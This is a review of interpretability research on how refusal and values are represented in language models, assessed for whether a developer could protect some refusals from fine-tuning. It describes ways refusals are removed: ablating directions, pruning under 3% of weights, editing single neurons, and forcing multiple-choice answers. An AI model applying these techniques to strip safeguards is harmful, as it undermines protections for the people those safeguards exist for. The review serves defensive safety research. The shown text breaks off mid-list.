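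Two directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers mix them, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one weakened the other there. They therefore set a stricter standard called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard, though each new one tended to remove fewer refusals than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the original difference-in-means direction.

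Removing a single well-chosen direction is usually enough to stop most refusals, so a defender can't count on the other directions as full backups. The strictly independent directions are a partial exception, since removing any one of them stopped only some refusals. For example, removing the first one in Gemma 2 2B let through roughly a third of harmful requests.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, meaning the number beyond which adding more makes little difference. In two small models, refusals that come from safety training needed only one, and several different directions worked about equally well. But when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions about nuclear physics, even five directions did not fully capture the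 refusal.

So a model can refuse in a way that a single direction does not control, but ordinary safety training doesn't seem to produce that kind of refusal. In this experiment, it came from an instruction in the prompt, which an attacker can delete. It would be interesting to know whether a developer could train it in deliberately.

Results for more recent models are much the same. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found multi-dimensional refusal in Qwen 3, which reasons at length before it answers. But *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that even when refusal occupies many dimensions, an attacker may not need to remove them all, and reports that refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove in newer open models.

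### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model has one signal for harmfulness and another for refusal.

In a chat model's prompt, a few formatting tokens after the user's last word mark the end of the user's turn. Without them, a model may stop refusing. The researchers therefore compared the activation at the end of the user's instruction with the one at the end of the formatting tokens. They paid special attention to the model's mistakes, which were harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused.

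When the model answered a harmful prompt, its activation at the end of the instruction was close to those for other harmful prompts. By the end of the formatting that followed, its activation was closer to those for harmless prompts that it answered. Harmless prompts that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In both cases, the model apparently represented whether the request was harmful, but its activations a few tokens later led to a response that didn't match.

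Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so the usual sufficiency test doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead gave the model a harmless request, such as making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

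A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mostly make the model more likely to produce words associated with refusing. That would fit the earlier finding that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

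Harmful fine-tuning had little effect on the harmfulness signal, even when it taught the model to comply. So this part of the model resists change, but it isn't a commitment, because the model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues used the signal to build a detector, which caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion for the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. A company that sells fine-tuning could run such a detector on its customers' altered models, but someone who has a model's open weights can choose not to run it.

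A model can also fail to refuse harmful requests when nobody has tampered with it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models in 18 languages. In several languages with less training data, a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the activations, yet the models often complied. As a remedy, *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the model's internal signals of harm and refusal more closely together.

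The harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, which may be the most useful finding for a protected tier. A model may therefore distinguish weapons from hate speech when it assesses a request, then use much the same mechanism to refuse both.

### When the answer format prevents a refusal

The same hazardous question can trigger the refusal signal in one format and not in another. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. They asked each model every question twice, once with instructions to answer with a letter and once as an open question without the options.

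The models refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. When Llama refused the open version of a question in most of ten attempts, it still answered the multiple-choice version, and its answers were correct about as often as on questions it never refused.

Llama's activations on open-ended questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The probability of refusal normally rose gradually from around layer 11, but with multiple choice it stayed near zero while the model settled on an answer letter between layers 15 and 18.

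To check whether choosing a letter interfered with refusing, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter was only part of what kept the model from refusing, since refusal was still unlikely and the effect was weaker in Qwen.

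The main lesson is that a multiple-choice score can show what a model knows but almost nothing about whether its refusals are intact. A developer who used such a test to check a protected refusal might not be able to tell whether it had survived. A refusal also offers little protection if it survives a million dollars' worth of fine-tuning but lapses when someone asks for the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

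### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether different refusals have different controls. The researchers calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four covered requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability it lacks, or treat it as a person. The last category consisted of harmless requests that sound harmful.

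The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, cosine similarities between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, while repeated estimates for the same category usually agreed at 0.95 or higher. The safety categories were much closer together. Crime and hate speech had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.40 for crime and incomplete requests. Even 0.40 is a large overlap in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where the similarity between two random directions would almost always be within 0.05 of zero. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since most of the directions were calculated using the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

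At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Some directions took more strength than others to reach these rates, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was much the same. If the directions were separate controls, adding the crime direction should have made the model refuse crimes and little else.

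The directions differed mainly in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. When they added the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar result when comparing refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety.

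Removing a direction gave a more mixed result. Joad and colleagues took out a single direction derived from safety prompts, and then tested 47 prompts per category that Gemma had originally refused. This is the share that each model still refused:

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
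| Unqualified professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| General safety, WildGuardMix prompts | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| General safety, CoCoNot prompts | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |

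Gemma's column is the easiest to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused, then reused them for the other two models. In Gemma, one edit removed nearly all the safety refusals but left almost half the refusals in three of the other categories.

Joad and colleagues conclude that the remaining refusals depend on additional components. That may be right, but the model may refuse some requests simply because it can't fulfill them. A text-only model, for example, can't transcribe an audio file, whatever happens to its refusal direction.

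Directions from single categories were much worse at removing refusals. In Gemma, the hate speech direction removed 0.4% of refusals in a test pool covering all the categories, while the best general-purpose direction removed 81%. A direction that fails to remove a refusal may just be poorly estimated, so the low figure shouldn't be taken as a sign that the refusals are hard to remove. Results varied widely with the prompts used to compute a direction. In Qwen, directions from five random draws of the same mixture removed between 17% and 64% of refusals.

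### What this means for a protected tier

If refusals share one control, removing it breaks them all and hardening it protects them all, so the resistance ratio between them stays close to 1.

To protect some refusals more than others, a developer needs controls that are separate in behaviour as well as in geometry, so that removing one leaves the others working. So far, the evidence that different kinds of safety refusal are separate is mostly geometric. The directions for crime and hate speech are distinguishable, but a single edit eliminated both refusals in Gemma. None of these studies compares a very dangerous category, such as nerve agents, with a mild one, such as insults, but nothing in them suggests that the more serious refusal is naturally better protected.

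There is some behavioural separation between broader kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks an activation into many simpler features, and switched off the 250 features most associated with each kind of refusal in Gemma 2 9B:

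| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about itself refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about itself | 95% | 35% |

This is the pattern that a protected tier would need, but the experiment used only 10 to 20 prompts per category. The drop to 35% also overstates the change. A second measure showed that the model had mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers and revealed little more than before. The drop to 55% did reflect greater compliance. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a later layer, switching off the features for harmful requests also weakened the other kind of refusal, so the separation didn't hold throughout the network.

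A developer may be able to make a model's refusals more separate through training. Khindkar and Povarova cite Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a model to produce a different token for each category of refusal and then found separate directions for controlling each category. This seems a more promising basis for a tier than hoping that refusals are already separate in existing models. Separate directions would not be enough by themselves, because an attacker who can find one can probably find several. The developer would also have to train the protected refusal to survive the loss of its direction, and check that disabling a shared component later in the model doesn't remove every refusal at once.

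## Looking for refusal in neurons, layers and weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and its activations change only as a result. A developer who wants to lock a few commitments before handing the model to customers therefore needs to know which weights those commitments depend on. The refusal direction doesn't identify them, because any of the layers might contribute to it. Several research groups have searched the weights themselves, with two results that are probably both right. Some found small parts of the network whose removal destroys refusals, while others found no part used only for safety.

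### Scoring every weight

The obvious way to test a weight is to set it to zero and see whether the model still refuses. With billions of weights, nobody can do this one at a time. The SNIP score, which comes from research on shrinking networks, estimates the effect for all of them at once. Let L be the loss on an example in which the model refuses a harmful request, so that L is low when the model finds the refusal likely. The gradient ∂L/∂w measures how quickly L changes as the weight w changes slightly. Setting w to zero changes it by its whole value, so the estimated effect is

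SNIP score of w = |w × ∂L/∂w|, averaged over many examples

A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weight and that all other weights stay fixed, so two weights that can each compensate for the other's removal could both get low scores.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied this score to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat. A high safety score alone is not very informative, because a model that refuses to list the steps of a fraud must first understand the request, and it needs grammar to write the refusal. The researchers therefore scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful instructions and once on ordinary answers to ordinary instructions. They then subtracted one list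 from the other:

safety-critical weights = (top q% by safety score) − (top p% by utility score)

Utility here means general usefulness. This invented example has six weights and one example of each kind:

| Invented weight | Value | Gradient on refusal | Safety score | Gradient on ordinary answer | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
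| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| E | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The top three weights for safety are A, B and E, and the top three for utility are A, C and F. The set difference is B and E. Weight A has the highest safety score, but ordinary answers depend on it even more, so removing it would damage everything the model does.

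Wei and colleagues also built a version that works on directions instead of single weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of rank one, ordered by how much they contribute. The researchers applied it to each layer's outputs on the safety examples, which gave them the output directions that matter most for refusing. Call the projection onto those directions Πₛ: it keeps the part of an output that lies along them and discards the rest. Call the same projection for ordinary answers Πᵤ. The part of the weight matrix W to remove is then

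ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

where I leaves a matrix unchanged. Πₛ W is the part of the matrix that refusals rely on, and multiplying by I − Πᵤ strips out whatever ordinary answers also rely on.

### Removing a few percent of Llama 2

The unaltered Llama 2 models complied with none of the harmful test instructions. Removing either under 3% of the weights or about 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 out of 4,096) pushed compliance above 90%. One setting of the rank method made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with 71% of requests in normal use and with 91% to 97% under two kinds of adversarial prompting and sampling. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 0.58. When the attacker could also use adversarial prompts, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough.

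Wei and colleagues describe utility as largely unaffected, which is fair for the rank result but overstates the case for the weights. They counted a model as usable if its accuracy was above 0.5. Three of the six tests offer two answers and the other three offer about four, so guessing would score around 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would therefore remove about 40% of the model's margin over guessing. The compliance figures may also be somewhat high, because any response without a typical refusal phrase counted as compliance, even if it was useless.

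The control experiment is probably the most informative part of the paper. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without first excluding those that also matter for utility, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank for safety cut accuracy to 0.38. So the parts of the network that contribute most to refusing are also essential to the model's other abilities. Wei and colleagues isolated a small remainder that is necessary for refusals but matters little for ordinary answers.

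They compared this with a more traditional search, which uses a simple classifier to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones based on the output of a single attention head. The classifier was over 95% accurate for more than half of the heads. But for the same loss of general accuracy, removing the best-scoring heads broke fewer refusals than removing the set difference. A head can carry information about harm without contributing much to refusal, which is similar to what Zhao and colleagues found with activations.

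They tested only the Llama 2-Chat family, because few openly available models then had strong safety training. They suggest that the small size of the safety-critical part might explain why refusals are so easy to remove, and that developers could use that size to measure a model's brittleness. The idea seems plausible, but testing one model family can't show whether refusals would be harder to remove if that part were larger.

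### Neurons that restore safety

Removal experiments show what refusal depends on. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead asked how much of the network has to change to make an unsafe model safe. They used versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters each. For each model, they prepared one version that followed instructions and a second that also had safety training. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked neurons by how much each neuron's activations differed between the two.

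They then had the first version write an answer and, at each token, replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons with those from the safety-trained version. Replacing 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety performance. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had no effect. Repeated searches found essentially the same neurons.

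The 90% figure depends on how one counts. The researchers measured safety with a separate model that gives each answer a cost, where lower is safer. One can instead calculate what share of the improvement from safety training came back when they replaced the neurons:

| Model | BeaverTails test set | HarmBench test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 71% |

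These are still large effects from about 5% of the neurons. But on HarmBench, between 18% and 29% of the improvement depended on something other than these neurons.

The experiment can't show that ordinary safety training concentrates its effects in these neurons, either. Chen and colleagues used a lightweight training method that only rescales activations, and they applied it only to the feed-forward parts of each layer. This training couldn't change the attention parts, so its effects were bound to appear in the feed-forward neurons. Training all the weights might well spread the same behaviour across more of the model.

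When the researchers repeated the search for helpfulness, they found many of the same neurons they had found for safety. Setting these shared neurons to the values that helpfulness training produces made the models less safe, and setting them to the values from safety training made the models less helpful. The neurons for reasoning were mostly different. If a developer kept the shared neurons from changing to protect refusals, customers might have trouble getting a more helpful model.

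An attacker does not have to change as much as 3% or 5%. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that interfering with any one of several neurons stopped most refusals in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because 3% of weights and 5% of neurons measure different things. Even the word "neuron" varies in meaning. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight, Chen and colleagues for a unit of the feed-forward part, and other researchers for a whole row or column of a weight matrix.

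### Safety layers

A region made of whole layers would be the most convenient for a developer to hold fixed, since most training software can already do this. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* argues that such a region exists in a few adjacent layers in the middle of the model, which are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

The first stage of the search measures the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts at each layer, where each pair is either two normal prompts or a normal and a malicious one. In the early layers, both kinds of pair are equally similar, so the model apparently isn't processing malicious prompts differently yet. The similarity curves separate somewhere in the middle layers and later level off. The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers up or down and counting how many harmless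 but alarming-sounding prompts the model then refuses.

The first stage holds up. A separate analysis in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same separation in the middle layers of every safety-trained model it covered. But a larger replication by Li, Su and colleagues, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), could not reproduce the second stage, even with the original code and a GPT-4 judge to count refusals. It found consistent curves across ten datasets in the first stage, but no unique set of layers across three datasets in the second.

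The remaining claim is about which layer first separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That layer isn't necessarily the one that determines whether the model refuses. Later layers inherit the separation through the residual stream, whether or not they contribute to it.

Other studies disagree about which parts of the network matter. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, note that some earlier work placed safety neurons in the feed-forward parts and some in the attention parts. The location also seems to depend on the model's design. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* reports that many critical weights are in the middle layers of ordinary models, but that these weights shift to late layers in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward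 blocks. Many of the largest open models use that design, so a map of the critical weights in Llama 2 may be of little use for them.

### Whether different datasets give the same map

If a safety region is a real feature of the network, it shouldn't matter much which harmful prompts a researcher uses to find it. Li and colleagues tested this with four published methods. They ran each on ten datasets of harmful prompts and calculated the overlap:

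overlap = components on all ten lists ÷ components on at least one list

An overlap of 1 means every dataset gave the same list. The researchers then subtracted the components that matter for utility and measured the overlap again. The layer method is missing from these results because of the failed replication. SNIP selects single weights, as does Wanda, a similar score based on changes in a layer's output. SafeNeuron selects rows or columns of weight matrices, and NLSR selects weights within a LoRA addition.

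| Method | Overlap | Overlap after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region, and that there may not be one. But the figures are weaker evidence against a stable region than they look. Ten random lists that each contained 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so most of these overlaps are far above chance. The measure is also strict, because it only counts weights that appear on all ten lists. If a true region existed and each dataset recovered a random 90% of it, with no false entries, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the region would appear on every list.

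The bigger worry is that the lists depend on the kind of data. Nine of the datasets came from one source. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of those nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, so the list seemed to be stabilizing. When the researchers instead finished with the tenth dataset, which came from a different source, the overlap fell by 23.7%. A developer who mapped a region with one set of prompts could easily miss weights that matter for requests worded differently. Language has a similar effect. Liang and colleagues found that the safety neurons for widely used languages overlapped fairly well, but those for languages with less training data overlapped less, both with English and with one another.

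Some dependence on the data would be encouraging for a protected tier, because it could mean that different refusals rely on different weights. Li and colleagues tried datasets that each covered one category, such as cybercrime, drugs, human trafficking or violence. With SNIP and Wanda, categories with similar prompts tended to share more weights (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), but with SafeNeuron the relationship was weak (0.12 to 0.28).

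This hints that refusals of different things depend on partly different weights. But the lists could also differ because a model needs some weights to understand a sentence about drugs and others to understand one about hacking, and subtracting a general list of utility weights may not remove them all. Li and colleagues measured only which weights appeared on each list. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to remove the weights for one category and check whether the model still refuses the others.

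### Directions that are strong for safety and for everything else

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, provide the strongest evidence against a separate region. They looked at what safety training had changed instead of scoring weights. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. They then applied SVD to the difference to find the directions in which alignment had moved the weights most. A set of such directions is a subspace, which a defence might try to shield from later training.

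The first question was whether harmful fine-tuning moves the weights within that subspace more than harmless fine-tuning does. Let Δ be a later update and P the projection onto the top directions. Then

energy-kept ratio = ‖PΔ‖² ÷ ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in Δ. For example, if an update is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the projection keeps (3, 0) and the ratio is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36.

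Ponkshe and colleagues trained the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. The energy-kept ratio was about the same for both updates and for random directions, and it rose in proportion to the number of directions. Harmful training didn't concentrate in the subspace that alignment had used.

When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the maths update that lay along the top alignment directions, the model gained more maths ability than it did from an equally large part along random directions. When they did the same with the harmful update, the model became more harmful than it did with random directions. They infer that the network is generally sensitive to the alignment directions, so moving along them changes behaviour a lot, whatever the training was for.

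Next they ran the experiment most relevant to a company selling fine-tuning. They trained on a mixture of maths data and harmful examples, with harmful examples making up a fifth of the mixture. Then they removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions, hoping to reduce harmfulness without losing maths ability. Both fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random ones, but reduced maths ability more.

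Some of the published numbers fit the conclusion less well. In the largest Qwen model, the whole mixed update raised maths accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping the top quarter of the alignment directions gave an accuracy of 0.75 and a harmfulness of 1.56, while keeping random directions gave 0.75 and about 1.40. The top directions therefore made the model more harmful than random ones did, but no more accurate. The difference is small and comes from another model's ratings, so it doesn't overturn the result, but the experiment would be worth repeating on larger models.

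The alignment directions might just have been the wrong ones to look at, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with each other. Take the main directions of two updates, Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ directions in a space of d dimensions:

subspace overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² ÷ (the smaller of k₁ and k₂)

The result is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger and 0 if the two are at right angles. For two random subspaces, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d, which is about 0.02 when the larger subspace has 100 dimensions and d is 4,096.

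If safety had its own subspace, the updates from alignment and harmful training should overlap the most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. In the main comparison, all pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the maths and harmful updates overlapped the most. With models trained only on safe answers, the maths and safety updates overlapped the most. Checks on individual layers and with another method of safety training gave similar results.

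They also ran the comparison on activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not reliably overlap more with each other than with those from maths prompts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the work on the refusal direction, because the overlap measure covers the directions along which activations vary most, and there can be a great many of those. A single direction could control refusal and still barely affect the total overlap.

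### A part that breaks refusal need not contain it

Wei and colleagues found a small part of the model that refusals need, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace used only for safety. The results differ because Wei and colleagues excluded everything that refusing shares with other abilities, then measured what happened when they removed what was left. Ponkshe and colleagues kept the shared part, which turned out to be most of what alignment had changed. A control experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this, since the weights with the highest safety scores were ones that the model needed for everything.

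A model may recognise harm and compose refusals using machinery that it shares with all its other work, yet depend on a few weights to link the two. Damaging those weights could then stop the refusals, even though the weights don't produce refusals by themselves. There may be several such weak links, and an attacker only needs to find one. Protecting one link leaves the others exposed and doesn't stop training from building a route around it. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem when they froze the weights they had identified as safety-critical and fine-tuning still broke the refusals.

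Research on factual knowledge had already found the same gap between locating something in a model and being able to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied a method called causal tracing in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns Seattle a probability of 0.923. Researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which lowers that probability to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one place in the network at a time. If Seattle becomes likely again, that place carries information about the fact.

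Editing methods of the time used such traces to decide which layer to change, and they worked very well. One of them, ROME, overwrote facts with a score of about 99% at its usual layer. Hase and colleagues checked 652 facts one by one, and many of them seemed to be stored in layers that the methods never touched. They then measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor could explain:

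| Used to predict editing success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 94.7% |
| How strongly tracing pointed to that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where a fact seemed to be stored added almost nothing to predictions of whether an edit would succeed. ROME scored above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so a successful edit at one layer was no evidence that the fact was stored there. Similarly, if cutting a certain set of weights stops a model from refusing, that set is one place where someone can change the behaviour, but there may be many more.

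One weakness of that study is that nobody knew where the model stored the facts, so the tracing method might have been at fault. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, removed this uncertainty by choosing the location themselves. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on general text could change all of them. They then used existing methods to try to make the models forget half of the groups.

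The methods did well when judged only by the models' answers. But they mostly altered the wrong weights, and attacks designed to recover the supposedly forgotten details brought them back. When Boglioni and colleagues used their knowledge of the right weights, even a simple method erased the details thoroughly and withstood the same attacks. Location therefore matters for lasting removal, though it hardly matters for changing an answer. However, the knowledge was confined to known weights from the start, and existing methods couldn't find those weights afterwards. Phone numbers are also much simpler than a disposition to refuse.

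### Maps that go out of date

Even an accurate map of the components a task depends on describes the model only as it was before further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, through fine-tuning on tasks such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of film reviews, and repeatedly identified the components each task depended on. Those components shifted a lot, even for a task the model could already do with over 85% accuracy. The attention components shifted much more than the feed-forward ones, and the components for tasks that draw on knowledge shifted less than those for tasks that require a skill.

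None of the tasks involved refusing, so it is still unclear whether the weights that matter for refusal also change with further training. If they do, a developer who identifies and locks the important weights at release could be protecting weights that no longer matter after a customer trains the model. A limit on what the model knows might be easier to track than a refusal.

A developer could also try to make the network easier to map. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and forgetting methods fixed and varied the model. With all three methods, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. A protected tier would need the same kind of separation between refusals.

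But a cleanly separated refusal is also easier to remove. Wei and colleagues propose the opposite, making safety depend on the weights that the model needs for everything else, so that an attacker can't remove it without ruining the model's other abilities. That would probably make refusals harder to break, but it would protect all of them together, and honest customers who train the model on something new would be changing those same shared weights. Ideally, a protected refusal would be hard to separate from the model's general abilities but easy to separate from its other refusals. None of the models in these studies was trained specifically to have that combination.

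## Whether broader values have a location, and which resist change

Broader values are harder to test than refusals, because a model that sounds fair in a questionnaire may still treat people unfairly when it sorts job applications. When researchers claim to have found a value inside a model, it therefore matters whether altering the part they found changed the model's actions, its opinions about imaginary dilemmas, or only its questionnaire answers.

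Most of this research uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, such as power (status and control over others) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Universalism is the closest of the ten to fairness. Honesty has no entry of its own, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to protect it.

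### Directions and neurons for values

Researchers can find a direction for a character trait much as they find the refusal direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these directions, called persona vectors. An automated process starts from a plain-language description of the trait, has the model answer questions both with the trait and with its opposite, and calculates the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. Adding the vector as the model runs strengthens the trait in its writing, and subtracting it weakens the trait. A developer can also use the vector to check whether fine-tuning has shifted the model's character.

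This shows that the model represents a trait it has been told to act out, but not that its ordinary behaviour depends on the same vector.

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues looked for values in individual neurons. They sorted Schwartz's values into four broad groups, told a model to immerse itself in one group of values or in its opposite, and then asked it about everyday dilemmas. They counted a neuron as a value neuron if the share of prompts that activated it differed by more than 3 percentage points between the two conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer qualified, and most of these were in the middle layers.

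The researchers then amplified the neurons that favoured a value and silenced those that opposed it. The model's written answers to new dilemmas and its scores on two existing sets of value questions both moved towards the value. Editing the same number of random neurons had little effect. So these neurons influence more than questionnaire answers, but the model only wrote about what it would do and didn't have to act. Three search methods designed for other purposes also found neurons that could be edited to give fairly high scores (4.20 to 4.42 out of 5 on one group of values, against 4.68 for the researchers' own method). Someone may therefore be able to change the same value in several places.

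A protected tier also requires that changing one value doesn't change the others. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026). For each of the ten values, they trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the activations, then picked the neurons whose output pointed most strongly along or against it. In Llama 3 8B, editing these neurons raised the share of answers that favoured achievement from 6% to 52%, while steering with a whole direction raised it to 28%.

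Both methods also moved values that the researchers had not aimed at. They call this leakage and measure it as follows:

leakage from value A to value B = rise in B when steering towards A ÷ rise in B when steering towards B

In an invented example, steering towards achievement raises the share of answers favouring power from 10% to 30%, while steering towards power itself raises it from 10% to 50%. The leakage is the first increase divided by the second, or 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Measured leakage across all 90 pairs of values averaged 0.673 with whole directions and 0.402 with neurons. Even the more precise method therefore moved other values, on average, about 40% as much as steering towards them directly did.

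Most of the remaining leakage went to closely related values. Yang and colleagues point out that Schwartz's values overlap by design, so no edit could separate them completely. A developer may therefore find it easier to protect fairness while leaving ambition adjustable than to separate fairness from kindness. As in Su and colleagues' work, the tests used written answers to single questions, so it's unclear how much would leak over a long task.

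### The lightest method that moves a value

If some values are already harder to change than others, a developer might be able to learn from the harder ones. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, in 625 imagined situations. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people.

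The models' answers often changed with the situation, but they varied around a fairly stable average. Most models were further from the nearest country's profile than any two countries were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of any country's population.

The researchers then tried to work out the lightest method that would move each value. They used four levels:

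1. prompting
2. asking the model to reason step by step before answering
3. fine-tuning on example answers or on preferences between answers
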